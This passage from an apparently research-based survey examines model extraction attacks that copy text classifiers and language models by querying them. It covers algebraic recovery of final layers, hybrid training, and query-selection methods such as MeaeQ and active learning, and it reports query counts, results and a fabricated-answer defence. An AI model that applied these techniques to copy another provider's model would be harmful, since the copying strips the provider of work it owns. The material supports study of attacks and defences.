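A missing dimension is often harmless. If text vectors never vary in some direction, the weight in that direction can't affect how the victim ranks the classes, and the copier doesn't need to know it. Problems arise when real text varies in directions that the random strings hardly cover. The copier then learns little from the queries about weights that matter for real text, and small rounding errors can make its estimates of those weights useless.

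### Results with a frozen encoder

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested two encoders, BERT-base and the smaller BERT-small, which has four layers and 512-number vectors. With frozen encoders, every copy agreed with its victim on 100% of inputs. The last column shows the victims' accuracy when the researchers also fine-tuned the encoder.

| Task | Encoder | Queries | Agreement | Accuracy of frozen victim | Accuracy of fine-tuned victim |
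|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-base | 769 | 100% | 75% | 91% |
| SST-2 | BERT-small | 513 | 100% | 70% | 87% |
| MNLI | BERT-base | 1,536 | 100% | 43% | 83% |
| MNLI | BERT-small | 1,024 | 100% | 45% | 77% |

The paper's table swaps the two MNLI query counts, apparently by mistake, since its text gives them as twice the vector length. In theory, MNLI needs no more queries than SST-2, so the extra queries were probably meant to reduce rounding errors.

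For SST-2, 769 queries is about 1/88 of the 1x budget that Krishna and colleagues used for the same task. At the Google prices given earlier, these queries would fit within one month's free allowance.

These frozen-encoder figures appear to come from real task sentences, although the researchers also ran the attack with random strings. The derivation implies that either kind of query should recover the same weights if the vectors are independent enough.

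The perfect scores come from victims so inaccurate that few owners would want them. Freezing BERT-base lowered accuracy by 16 points on SST-2 and by 40 on MNLI, where the frozen victim was only ten points better than guessing. Some of this loss may have been avoidable. The researchers trained the final layer for three passes at a learning rate typical for fine-tuning a whole model, but a new layer on a frozen encoder often benefits from a higher rate. A better-trained final layer would be just as easy to copy, because the algebra works for any weights.

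### What fine-tuning the encoder breaks

Most of the victims described so far had fine-tuned encoders, and the copier can't compute their vectors exactly. Let c be the public encoder's vector for a text and c′ the victim's. The victim's log-odds are then

v · c′ + d = v · c + d + v · (c′ − c)

The copier's equations leave out the last term, which varies from text to text. If c′ were always the same linear function of c, this wouldn't matter, because the solved weights would account for the change. But fine-tuning adjusts every layer of a deep network, so c′ is generally not a linear function of c. Least squares then finds the linear rule that best fits the victim's answers on the texts the copier sent.

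Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues measured the damage by training victims with different learning rates for the encoder, from zero up to the rate they used for the final layer. As the rate rose, the victims became more accurate, but their agreement with the copies fell from 100%. The copies' accuracy rose slightly at first, because the victims were better, and then fell as the public vectors became too inaccurate.

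At the highest rate, the researchers compared random strings with real task inputs. The random strings were nonsensical text of up to 128 tokens, used in pairs for MNLI. The copier sent 1,536 queries to each BERT-base victim and 1,024 to each BERT-small victim.

| Victim | Queries | Agreement on real inputs | Agreement on random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | Task inputs | 81% | 89% |
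| | Random strings | 63% | 90% |
| SST-2, BERT-small | Task inputs | 74% | 76% |
| | Random strings | 67% | 86% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | Task inputs | 41% | 21% |
| | Random strings | 36% | 74% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | Task inputs | 48% | 39% |
| | Random strings | 33% | 88% |

The copies made from random strings predicted the victim's answers fairly well on new random strings but poorly on real text. For the BERT-base victim on SST-2, agreement on real sentences was only 13 percentage points above chance (50%). On MNLI, it was close to chance (one third).

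A copy can match the victim on nonsense but not on real text because a linear rule may match a curved one over a short range and diverge from it elsewhere. Suppose the public encoder gives each text one number c, between 0 and 2 for random strings and between 3 and 5 for reviews, and the victim's log-odds after fine-tuning are (c − 1)(4 − c). The victim then answers "positive" when c is between 1 and 4, and "negative" otherwise.

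The copier sends two random strings, with c = 0 and c = 2, and gets log-odds of −4 and 2. The straight line through those points is 3c − 4, which is positive when c is above 1.33. On random strings, the copy is wrong only when c is between 1 and 1.33, a sixth of their range. On reviews, the copy always answers "positive", while the victim switches to "negative" at c = 4, so the copy is wrong for half of their range. More random strings would improve the fit between 0 and 2, but would not show the copier that the curve turns down above 2.

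In this example, a copier who sent reviews would instead do badly on nonsense. But the actual BERT-base copy of the SST-2 model, made using only real sentences, agreed with the victim on 89% of random strings and 81% of real sentences.

One possible reason is that the victim put most random strings in the same class. A copy that also favoured that class would score well on nonsense without having learned much, and the 90% for the random-string copy would be less impressive too. The paper doesn't report how the victim's answers were divided between the classes. Favouring one class could also explain the 21% on MNLI, which is worse than random guessing. For example, if the victim labelled most random pairs "neutral" and the copy labelled most of them "contradiction", they would rarely agree.

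More queries helped on SST-2, but the gains slowed after about 1,536. The BERT-base copy reached 83% agreement with 1,821 real sentences. On MNLI, the BERT-base copy reached only 44% with 3,456 real pairs. When the public vectors differ from the victim's, extra equations give a better estimate of the best linear rule for those vectors, but that rule may still match the victim poorly.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues emphasise that the algebraic attack reached 83% agreement with far fewer queries than the 67,349 used in the earlier learning-based attack. The comparison is less favourable in light of their later experiments, in which a BERT-base surrogate fine-tuned on answers to just 1,536 WIKI queries agreed with an SST-2 victim on 91.6% of inputs. The victim was a slightly different model, but ordinary training on off-topic text still did much better than the algebraic attack did with the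 same number of real review sentences. Training can adjust the surrogate's encoder to follow the victim's, while the algebraic attack leaves the public encoder unchanged.

### Combining training with algebra

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in a hybrid attack:

1. The copier sends WIKI queries and fine-tunes a surrogate on the soft labels, as Krishna and colleagues did.
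2. The copier discards the surrogate's final layer but keeps its encoder, which should now be closer to the victim's than the public one is.
3. The copier runs the same queries through this encoder and solves for a new final layer by least squares, using the answers they already have.

The hybrid needs no extra queries and little extra computing. It can improve the copy because training and least squares have different objectives. Training reduces cross-entropy in small steps, with a penalty that keeps the weights small, and stops after a few passes. Least squares solves directly for the weights whose outputs best match the victim's log-odds.

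The researchers tested the hybrid with six kinds of encoder on each of SST-2, MNLI and AG News, a task that sorts news stories by topic. They report that with the larger of two query budgets, a tenth the size of the victim's training set, the hybrid was more accurate than training alone in 17 of 18 cases. In one of the 17, RoBERTa on SST-2, the two scores are the same to three decimal places.

| Victim | Queries | Accuracy, training alone | Accuracy, hybrid | Agreement, training alone | Agreement, hybrid |
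|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 6,734 | 88.5% | 88.6% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| SST-2, ALBERT-base | 6,734 | 88.1% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 39,270 | 70.6% | 70.2% | 75.2% | 74.7% |
| MNLI, DistilBERT | 39,270 | 61.3% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 69.4% |
| AG News, BERT-base | 12,000 | 89.7% | 90.5% | 91.3% | 92.4% |

DistilBERT on MNLI had the largest gain, 3 points of accuracy and 4 of agreement. Over all 18 cases, the average gain in accuracy was 0.7 points and the median was 0.3. These gains are small but probably not just luck. Both versions of each copy use the same encoder, so differences between training runs largely cancel out, and the hybrid did better on all three tasks.

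With only two queries per number in the encoder's vector, the hybrid did worse than training alone in most cases. It added 6.3 points for ALBERT on SST-2 but lost 9 points for RoBERTa on AG News. The researchers suggest that the surrogate's encoder was not yet close enough to the victim's. Least squares also had only about twice as many equations as unknowns, so it could fit much of the error in the vectors as if it were information about the victim.

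### The final layer of a production language model

A language model's final layer has the same form as a classifier's, with one class for each token that could come next. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from OpenAI's ada and babbage models with about $4 and $12 worth of queries. Without a public encoder, they couldn't compute the vectors c, so they recovered the weights only up to an unknown linear transformation. The attack relied on interfaces that returned log-probabilities and also let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. According to the researchers' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google and OpenAI responded by limiting requests that combined the two features, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. The post also says the method can't reach a second layer, because its algebra fails after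 a single non-linear step. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated that narrowing down the final layer further would cost over $150,000 in queries for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that rounding errors can reveal the common shift in some systems that let users adjust token scores. They then extracted the output layer of a very small language model, again up to a linear transformation, using only the tokens it generated.

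## Copying with a few hundred queries

The algebraic attack needs only a few hundred queries, but it doesn't work against a fine-tuned victim that returns only hard labels. The copier then has to train a surrogate, which usually takes more data. Krishna's smallest sentiment attack used 6,735 queries, and random-word queries already did poorly with that many.

Price is rarely the reason for sending only a few hundred queries, because a few thousand short ones cost little or nothing. More likely reasons are rate limits or the fear that a long run of odd queries will alert the provider.

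### Choosing the sentences in advance

Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, developed an attack for budgets this small. It takes its queries from WikiText-103, but chooses them carefully:

1. The copier writes a short description of the task, such as "This is a movie review."
2. A public model trained on MNLI takes each Wikipedia sentence as the premise and the description as the hypothesis. The copier keeps the sentence if the model gives "entailment" a probability of at least 95%.
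3. The same model turns each remaining sentence into a vector. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the vectors into as many groups as the copier has queries.
4. From each group, the copier sends the sentence whose vector is closest to the group's centre.

The distance between two vectors u and v is 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is zero when they point in the same direction. Ideally the copier would send the set of sentences with the largest total distance between them, but finding that set exactly would take far too long, so the copier approximates it by clustering.

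Suppose the filter leaves three similar sentences about critics praising a film and one about critics panning a film, and the copier can send two. Three of the six possible pairs contain only praise, so a random choice would miss the negative sentence half the time. Clustering would put the three similar sentences in one group and the fourth in another, and the copier would send one from each.

Filtering and clustering run on the copier's own computer and use no queries. On SST-2, Dai and colleagues found that the filter helped at every budget. Clustering helped less as the budget grew, because the copier was sending a larger share of the filtered sentences anyway.

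### The missing test of random words

Dai and colleagues compare their method with "random sampling", which they credit to Krishna and colleagues. The name is misleading because this baseline sends random Wikipedia sentences, not random words. Dai and colleagues mention in a footnote, without giving figures, that they also tried random words, found that the method "does not work well", and left it out.

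The baseline may not use intact sentences. One of its printed examples describes a song that "peaked at number imperial", and others contain similar stray words. It therefore looks like Krishna's WIKI method, which replaces rare words with random ones.

The footnote is plausible. If 201 random-word queries averaged 20 words each, they would contain 4,020 draws from the list of 10,000 words, and about two thirds of the list would never appear. The surrogate would have to guess the sentiment of those words from its pretraining. Still, without figures we can't tell whether random words failed completely or just did worse than sentences.

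### Results at the smallest budgets

The victims and surrogates were BERT-base models, and the victims returned only hard labels. The hate-speech task used posts from a white-supremacist forum. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of agreement with the victim over ten runs. The "Uncertainty" method sends queries in rounds, each time choosing the sentences that the current surrogate classifies with the least confidence.

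| Task | Queries | Random sentences | Uncertainty | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2 ± 0.0% | 53.2 ± 7.7% | 75.8 ± 4.5% |
| | 574 | 47.7 ± 5.2% | 78.7 ± 6.4% | 81.0 ± 2.6% |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8 ± 7.7% | 74.1 ± 8.1% | 82.5 ± 3.6% |
| | 536 | 78.6 ± 8.0% | 82.8 ± 5.2% | 86.5 ± 1.5% |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4 ± 3.8% | 56.3 ± 4.4% | 65.3 ± 9.1% |
| | 320 | 63.2 ± 8.0% | 72.6 ± 5.5% | 79.9 ± 2.0% |
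| AG News | 360 | 75.9 ± 3.4% | 76.3 ± 7.4% | 81.9 ± 3.3% |
| | 960 | 82.3 ± 3.0% | 84.0 ± 0.9% | 85.3 ± 1.8% |

MeaeQ had the highest average every time, and usually the most consistent results. Consistency matters because someone copying a classifier may get only one attempt and have no labelled text to check the copy with. With 201 random sentences, the best of the ten SST-2 copies agreed with the victim on 80.7% of test sentences, but the average was 67.8%.

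MeaeQ's lead over random sentences is partly due to luck or training details. Another baseline also drew Wikipedia sentences at random, but in several rounds, and reached 73.9% on SST-2 with 201 queries. The two random methods should perform about equally, yet they differ by six points. On AG News, the multi-round baseline reached 81.1% with 360 queries, almost matching MeaeQ. Dai and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia already resembles news, which leaves the filter little to improve.

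On SST-2, the 201 chosen sentences produced a copy with 81.0% accuracy. Krishna's RANDOM surrogate reached 75.9% with 6,735 queries, although it was a larger model and received soft labels. The victim models differed slightly, but that is unlikely to explain why RANDOM did worse with more than thirty times as many queries.

The benefit of choosing queries carefully seems to fade soon after the first few hundred. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues reached 91.6% agreement on SST-2 with 1,536 ordinary WIKI queries, more than MeaeQ reached with 536. Their victim model returned soft labels, so part of the difference may come from the extra information in its answers.

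### Six useful answers out of 191

The hate-speech copies trained on 191 random sentences learned nothing. Their accuracy was exactly 50.0% in all ten runs, which almost certainly means each copy gave every post the same label. If so, the 45.2% agreement is the share of test posts to which the victim gives that label. A copy that always gave the other label would have agreed with the victim 54.8% of the time.

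Dai and colleagues blame class imbalance. When they sent random sentences to a hate-speech classifier, the ratio between the two answers was as high as 30 to 1. At that ratio, one answer in 31 belongs to the rarer class:

191 / 31 ≈ 6

The copier gets about 185 examples of one class and six of the other. A surrogate that ignores the text and always gives the common answer is right on 97% of its training data, so learning to use the text can raise its training accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. Each answer carries at most 0.21 bits by the entropy formula given earlier, and all 191 together carry no more information than 39 evenly split answers would.

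Doubling the budget to 382 queries raised the expected number of examples of the rarer class to about 12, but average accuracy was still 50.0%. With 574 queries, the expected number was about 19, and some copies began to learn. Average accuracy rose to 51.7%, and the best copy reached 61.1%. Giving the rarer class more weight in training might have led the copies to predict it more often, but it would not have supplied more examples.

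Imbalance may also explain why the uncertainty method improved so quickly, from 53.2% agreement with 191 queries to 78.7% with 574. The method uses the surrogate to pick the next queries, and a surrogate that has seen only a few examples of a class is bad at finding more. MeaeQ avoids this problem because it chooses its sentences before training the surrogate.

For hate speech, MeaeQ's task description was "This is a hate speech", so the filter selected for a class that random sentences rarely fall into. Words such as "antisemitic" and "racist" became common in the queries. Many of the chosen sentences describe hatred without expressing it, including one about the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele's view of Jews, but they were evidently close enough to hate speech to be useful.

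The film-review description doesn't mention either class. It probably works because Wikipedia sentences about reviews usually report praise or criticism, so the victim's answers include both classes. Dai and colleagues don't report the ratio of answers after filtering, which would show how much of MeaeQ's gain comes from better balance and how much from more relevant text.

### Wikipedia, film excerpts and full reviews

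To test the effect of relevance more directly, Dai and colleagues attacked the IMDB classifier with randomly selected text from three sources: Wikipedia, SST-2's film-review excerpts and IMDB's own training reviews. The table shows average agreement, with MeaeQ's results for comparison.

| Source of queries | 120 queries | 200 | 320 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | 53.4% | 59.8% | 63.2% | 66.8% |
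| Wikipedia, chosen by MeaeQ | 65.3% | 73.4% | 79.9% | |
| SST-2, random | 70.8% | 72.3% | 76.5% | 77.4% |
| IMDB, random | 75.5% | 80.0% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

A copier with 120 real IMDB reviews did better than one with 800 random Wikipedia sentences. IMDB reviews are long, so each query contained more opinion than a single sentence could. Length can't fully explain the difference, because the short SST-2 excerpts also beat random Wikipedia sentences by at least ten points at every budget.

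MeaeQ closed much of the gap with review text by selecting Wikipedia sentences that resemble reviews. With 120 queries, it still trailed both randomly chosen film-review excerpts and real IMDB reviews. With 200 it was slightly ahead of the excerpts, and with 320 it came within five points of the IMDB reviews. Anyone who can get reviews from the web would therefore do better to use them than to search Wikipedia for similar text, at least when the query budget is this small.

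### Copying a ChatGPT-based classifier

Dai and colleagues also attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. They instructed it to label sentences as hateful or not, without any fine-tuning for the task, and it classified 83.3% of the test posts correctly. They then trained four surrogates on its answers to about 1,531 queries.

| Surrogate | Random sentences, agreement | Uncertainty, agreement | MeaeQ, agreement | MeaeQ, accuracy |
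|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 43.7% | 43.9% | 79.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 43.9% | 45.6% | 75.3% | 71.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 51.9% | 57.3% | 82.4% | 77.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 59.8% | 76.6% | 85.4% | 79.5% |

These are the best results from ten runs, so they overstate what a copier could expect from a single run. Even the best GPT-2 Small copy trained on random sentences had an accuracy of exactly 50.0%, as if it had given every post the same label.

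The MeaeQ results show that a small classifier can learn one narrow task from a much larger general model without sharing that model's weights or design. RoBERTa did better than GPT-2, which fits RoBERTa's usual strength in classification. The experiment doesn't show whether a newer model's answers would be easier or harder to copy than those of GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

### Larger budgets of ordinary text

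The uncertainty method comes from *ACTIVETHIEF*, in which Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) copied text classifiers without BERT. Their main victim was a small convolutional network with pretrained word vectors. The surrogate had the same design but learned its word vectors from scratch. It was trained on hard labels for 10,000 to 30,000 Wikipedia sentences, so the copier started with much less knowledge of English and used far more queries than in MeaeQ.

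Pal and colleagues used active learning, which means using the model trained so far to choose each round of queries. Besides selecting by uncertainty, they tried K-centre, which picks the sentence whose predicted probabilities are furthest from those of every sentence already chosen.

Suppose there are two classes, and the surrogate gives the two sentences already sent a 50% and a 90% probability of being "positive". It gives three candidates 55%, 70% and 10%. Uncertainty picks the 55% candidate because it is closest to an even split. K-centre picks the 10% candidate because it is farthest from the nearest sentence already sent, at 40 points. This gives the copier a likely "negative" example, which it didn't have before.

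The table gives agreement on real test data. MR is a set of positive and negative sentences from film reviews, much like SST-2. QC, a set of questions sorted into six types, appears only in an earlier version of the work, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

| Task | 10,000 random | 10,000 K-centre | 30,000 random | 30,000 K-centre | All 89,000 | 100,000 noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
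| MR | 76.5% | 77.1% | 82.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% | 75.8% |
| IMDB | 71.7% | 77.7% | 79.2% | 82.9% | 86.4% | 53.2% |
| AG News | 74.5% | 75.9% | 84.2% | 86.0% | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| QC | 53.0% | 56.8% | 60.4% | 71.8% | 77.8% | 21.6% |

K-centre beat random choice in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. The individual figures are noisy. On IMDB, for example, random choice scored 78.8% with 15,000 queries and 74.7% with 20,000. The full collection gave the best copy on every task, so sending more sentences helped at least as reliably as choosing them well.

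The "noise" column is the closest thing here to a test of random words. *ACTIVETHIEF* (2020) calls the noise "discrete uniform", which for a text model presumably means that every word is equally likely to be drawn. Its supplementary material gives the vocabulary as the 5,000 most frequent words in the dataset. On MR, 100,000 of these queries did about as well as 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, but on the other three tasks they did far worse. Pal and colleagues attribute the poor results to the victim rarely predicting some classes on noise, a problem that Dai and colleagues later found with random sentences.

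A BERT surrogate needs far fewer queries. In the MeaeQ experiments, 335 random Wikipedia sentences gave 76.6% agreement on SST-2. Pal's network reached about the same agreement on MR with 10,000 queries. The victims and test sets differ, but the comparison suggests that pretraining can replace many queries.

### Reviews and news as queries

In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) copied four BERT classifiers using soft labels. Their queries were natural text from a related field, either Amazon reviews or news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Two of the classifiers judged the sentiment of reviews from Trustpilot and Yelp. The other two sorted AG News stories and blog posts by topic.

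| Victim | Queries at 0.1x | Reviews, 0.1x | News, 0.1x | Reviews, 1x | News, 1x | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 710 | 36.8% | 18.0% | 88.2% | 83.1% | 97.1% |
| Trustpilot | 2,214 | 80.0% | 79.2% | 85.3% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| AG News | about 11,200 | 86.6% | 89.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Yelp | about 52,000 | 92.4% | 88.2% | 94.1% | 91.1% | 95.6% |

Only the blog attack collapsed at a query budget of 0.1x the training set size, and it was the only one with fewer than a thousand queries. Even if the victim had spread its answers evenly across the ten topics, the copier would have had only 71 examples of each. Stating budgets as multiples of the training set size hides how few queries the blog attack had, because 0.1x is a tiny sample for the blog classifier and a large one for Yelp.

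The choice of text also mattered most when queries were scarce. With 3,549 queries, the copied blog classifier reached 84.6% accuracy using reviews and 32.9% using news. By 7,098 queries, the gap had shrunk to five percentage points. For AG News, where even the smallest attack used over 11,000 queries, accuracy with reviews and with news never differed by more than 2.6 points.

The Trustpilot results may be less impressive than they look, because He and colleagues don't report how common the most frequent rating is. A copy could have reached much of its 80% by favouring that rating.

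A follow-up paper, *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021), added a smaller version of AG News with at most 11,657 training stories. At 0.1x, copies made with reviews reached 50.9% accuracy and copies made with news reached 61.7%, against 80.0% for the victim. The larger AG News classifier had been much easier to copy at the same multiple, which again suggests that the number of queries matters more than the multiple.

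Chen and colleagues also measured what share of each test set's words appeared in the queries. The source with more shared words gave the better copy on all four original tasks at 1x. But reviews contained 47.2% of the blog test set's words and news contained 44.8%, a difference too small to explain a 52-point gap in accuracy at half that budget. The victim may have put most news articles into a few of its ten topics, though neither paper reports how often it chose each topic.

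### Query selection in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on small budgets mostly concerns large generative models, whose replies contain far more than a class label. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compare six attacks on such models with budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries, none of which sends random words. Four draw on a pool of ordinary instructions and test questions, a fifth puts questions from that pool into templates, and the sixth starts from a few seed questions and adds follow-ups.

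A copier can use each answer to find the next query. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a copier who picks out names and concepts in a model's replies, turns them into new questions, and sends the ones that score as most surprising under the surrogate. After 500 queries to GPT-4.1, the surrogate gave the same answer as GPT-4.1 on 62.3% of questions in MedQA, a medical test.

The provider can interfere with this method. Dai and Dong inserted pointers to obsolete medical topics into the replies, and the attacker wasted queries following them. Agreement fell by about 8 points for this attacker and by 3.8 for one listed as "Random Sampling". Dai and Dong credit that baseline to Krishna and colleagues, but the MeaeQ paper gives them the same credit for its Wikipedia sentences, so "Random Sampling" may not mean random words.

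Another option is to generate realistic queries from scratch. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) did this for image classifiers with a diffusion model. They report an effective attack that used fewer queries than the victim model had training images, while comparable attacks with artificial images usually needed millions of queries.

A copier could do the same for text by asking a language model to write equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts. The victim might not label every post as intended, but if it mostly did, 191 queries would yield about 95 examples of each class instead of six of the rarer class.

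## Random letters, random words, Wikipedia sentences and real task data compared

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) compared four sources of text, sending the same number of queries from each to the same MNLI victim. The paper is much more sceptical than Krishna's earlier one about how much money copying saves, although Nicolas Papernot worked on both.

### Four sources and their confusing names

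The paper's "Random" queries are random letters. Its "Nonsensical" queries are what Krishna and colleagues called RANDOM, so the two papers' names are easy to confuse. The examples below are invented.

| Name in the paper | How the researchers made the text | Example | Closest source in Krishna's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Sampled letter by letter from WikiText-103 | tqe oavhr ni sselt | None |
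| Nonsensical | Sampled word by word from WikiText-103 | copper evening seventh against hill | RANDOM |
| Wiki | Real WikiText-103 sentences | The bridge opened to traffic in spring | WIKI, which also replaces rare words |
| Prior knowledge | Drawn from the victim's own training data | I am a lacto-vegetarian | Real data |

The "random" queries that did badly on MNLI were random letters, which Krishna and colleagues never tried, so the result is not a failure to reproduce their 2019 attack.

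The victim was a BERT-base model that returned soft labels, and the budget was 1x, or 392,702 queries. Shafran and colleagues gave the copier between 0% and 50% of the victim's real training pairs and filled the rest of the budget with pairs from one other source: random letters, random words or Wikipedia text. At 10%, the copier sent 39,270 real pairs and 353,432 filler pairs. A baseline copier sent only the real pairs. Comparing the two shows how much the filler adds for someone who already has some task data.

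### How much each source was worth

Most of the copies' accuracy came from the real pairs. Without filler, the copy reached 77.85% accuracy with a tenth of the real pairs and 81.94% with half of them, compared with 83.64% for the victim. Measured above chance, the copies recovered 88% and 97% of the victim's accuracy. Filling the other half of the budget with almost 200,000 queries raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

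Filler mattered more when copiers had little or no real data, and in those cases the results depended on its source. Shafran and colleagues report that random letters did much worse than the other sources. They plot these results but don't print most of the values. The plot's scale starts at 60%, which suggests that even the random-letter copy stayed well above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Overlap between premise and hypothesis may explain how a copy could learn anything about inference from strings of letters. The researchers followed Krishna's set-up, which presumably included making each hypothesis by replacing three words of the premise. If so, the victim's answers could still depend on how much the two strings overlapped, and the surrogate could learn that relationship. This is only a guess, and a random-letter test on SST-2 would help to check it, because single sentences have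 no overlap to learn from.

In Krishna's experiments, a BERT-base copy of a BERT-base victim reached 75.7% from 392,702 WIKI queries. Shafran's baseline copier scored two points higher with a tenth as many queries, all of them real pairs. The comparison is loose because the two victims were trained separately, but one real pair seems to have been worth more than ten altered Wikipedia pairs.

### Why words work better than letters

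Images of random pixels also worked badly when Shafran and colleagues copied an image classifier, so random words are the exception among the meaningless queries they tried. They attribute this to the fairly small vocabulary that nonsense made from real words shares with real text. The victim classifier therefore handles both in much the same way, and its outputs for nonsense help predict its outputs for real text.

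If the copier picks each letter with equal chance, a five-letter string will spell "never" about once in 12 million tries. Random-word queries contain "never" as often as any other word on the list, so the copier can repeatedly observe its effect on the victim's answers. BERT can still process random letters, because it splits an unfamiliar string into shorter pieces from its vocabulary. But many of these pieces are only a letter or two long, and learning how they affect the victim's answers helps little with ordinary sentences.

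The comparison between random letters and random words supports this explanation fairly well. Neither kind of query has grammar or meaning, so the advantage of random words must come from the words themselves.

On MNLI, the copier seems to need both suitable words and a suitable way of pairing sentences. Krishna's copies did badly when the two sentences of each query were unrelated, even if every word came from MNLI. Real English words don't always work either, as the failure with COVID-19 vocabulary showed.

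### A victim that misleads the copier

Random-word extraction works only if the victim's behaviour on nonsense resembles its behaviour on real text. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line that separates two classes, where real inputs all lie along the middle part. If the same line continues on both sides, the copier has only one number to learn, the slope, and can find it from points anywhere. If the boundary follows a different line on each side of the middle, the copier has five numbers to learn and can't tell which of them matter.

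To test whether attacks rely on this continuity, the researchers built a victim that breaks it. It gives its normal answer when it is confident and a fabricated one when it isn't. They prepared the fabricated answers as follows:

1. They took 5,000 training examples of each class and recorded the victim's scores for them. From these they built a statistical model that could generate similar scores for each class.
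2. They used a public BERT-base model to turn the examples into vectors, sorted each class into five clusters and kept the centre of each cluster. With three classes, MNLI has 15 centres.
3. They assigned a different, wrong class to each centre. Two centres that both belong to "contradiction" might stand for "neutral" and "entailment".
4. For each low-confidence query, they found the nearest centre and returned generated scores for the class assigned to it.

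Similar queries usually get the same fabricated class, so the answers look like those of a working classifier. A copy trained on these answers learns boundaries that the real victim doesn't have.

This reduced the accuracy of the copies, most of all for copiers with little real data. In some cases, copiers that used the extra queries did no better than the baseline copier, or did worse. The effect was weaker for random words and Wikipedia sentences. According to Shafran and colleagues, both are so similar to real MNLI text that the rule can't reliably separate them from it. The victim answers many of these queries with high confidence, so the copier still receives the real answers.

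This result shows that a confidence threshold is a poor filter for word-level nonsense. It is weaker evidence that nonsense resembles real text, because a classifier can be confident about text very unlike its training data, as Gupta's RoBERTa model was about altered MNLI pairs.

The same rule might work better for sentiment. Krishna and colleagues printed six RANDOM sentiment queries, four of which received probabilities between 76% and 87%. Shafran's rule first lowers the victim's confidence, in a way explained below, which would reduce these to between 64% and 72%. All four would then fall below 75%, the lowest threshold Shafran and colleagues tried, and would receive fabricated answers. Six chosen examples from a different victim aren't enough to establish this, and the only text task Shafran and colleagues tested was MNLI. If the pattern holds, the random-word attack that needs the least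 knowledge of the task is also the easiest to counter with fabricated answers.

Shafran and colleagues present the altered victim as an experimental tool rather than a defence. If used as a defence, it would give customers fabricated answers whenever it was unsure about a genuine input. The rule also applies to each query separately, whereas *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem, in which weak signals add up over many requests.

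### From 45% to 0.01%

The rule reduces the victim's confidence with a setting called temperature, T, which divides every score before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(sₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

At temperature T = 1, this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing which class is most likely. If the scores for three classes are 4, 0 and 0, the top class gets 96.5% at T = 1 and 78.7% at T = 2.

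Shafran and colleagues also used confidence to estimate how often a random query lands "in distribution", meaning among inputs like the victim's training data. They counted a query as in distribution if the victim gave its top class more than 90%. At T = 1, 45% of random MNLI queries passed. At T = 2, only 0.01% did. (An appendix prints the second figure as 0.01 without a percent sign, but the main text has 0.01%.)

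Out of 392,702 queries, 45% is about 177,000 and 0.01% is about 39. The queries and the victim's ranking of the classes are the same in both cases, and only the strictness of the test differs. For a three-class model, passing 90% at T = 2 requires an original probability between 98.8% and 99.4%, depending on how the rest is split between the other two classes. So the victim gave its top class a probability above 90% on many random queries, but above 99% on almost none.

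Shafran and colleagues use the lower figure, 0.01%, to argue that a copier without task data will almost never produce a useful query by chance. Raising the temperature does help separate random queries from real ones, which is why they chose T = 2 for their altered victim. But 0.01% is far too low an estimate of how many queries are useful. Krishna's RANDOM sentiment copy worked well even though most of the printed queries would have failed even the looser test, so an answer can evidently be informative about real text without passing a test for being in distribution.

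### The victim as a source of labels

The experiments serve a wider argument about money. Shafran and colleagues reason that

- a copier needs either real task data or a very large number of queries,
- a copier who has real task data gets nothing from the victim except labels for it, and
- people can often buy labels elsewhere at a low price.

If all three are true, extraction saves much less than it seems to, because someone with many unlabelled reviews could pay a crowdsourcing service to label them instead.

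The evidence for the second claim comes from training copies on the same real inputs with the victim's soft labels (its output probabilities), its hard labels or the original human labels. The results were nearly identical, except that soft labels gave a small advantage when the copier had very few inputs. With 30% of the training data, copies learned no faster from soft labels than from human labels.

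Part of this similarity may come from the experimental design. The copier's real inputs came from the victim's training data, and models usually reproduce the labels of their training examples more reliably than those of new ones. The victim's hard labels would therefore be almost the same as the human labels. The researchers expected that new data of the same kind could work equally well as queries. Comparing labels on such data would be a fairer test, because the victim's outputs would contain more of its own errors and uncertainty.

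Soft labels helped more when the queries were less like real data. In the image experiments, a copier that had 1% of the real images and spent the rest of its query budget on random pixels reached 26.4% accuracy with hard labels and 47.2% with soft labels. With 10% of the real images, soft labels added only 1.25 points. The gain was even smaller on MNLI. Random letters appear to be the exception, because the scale of the plots extends down to about 45% when hard-label results are included.

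The argument about price uses a simple inequality. Copying is worthwhile only if

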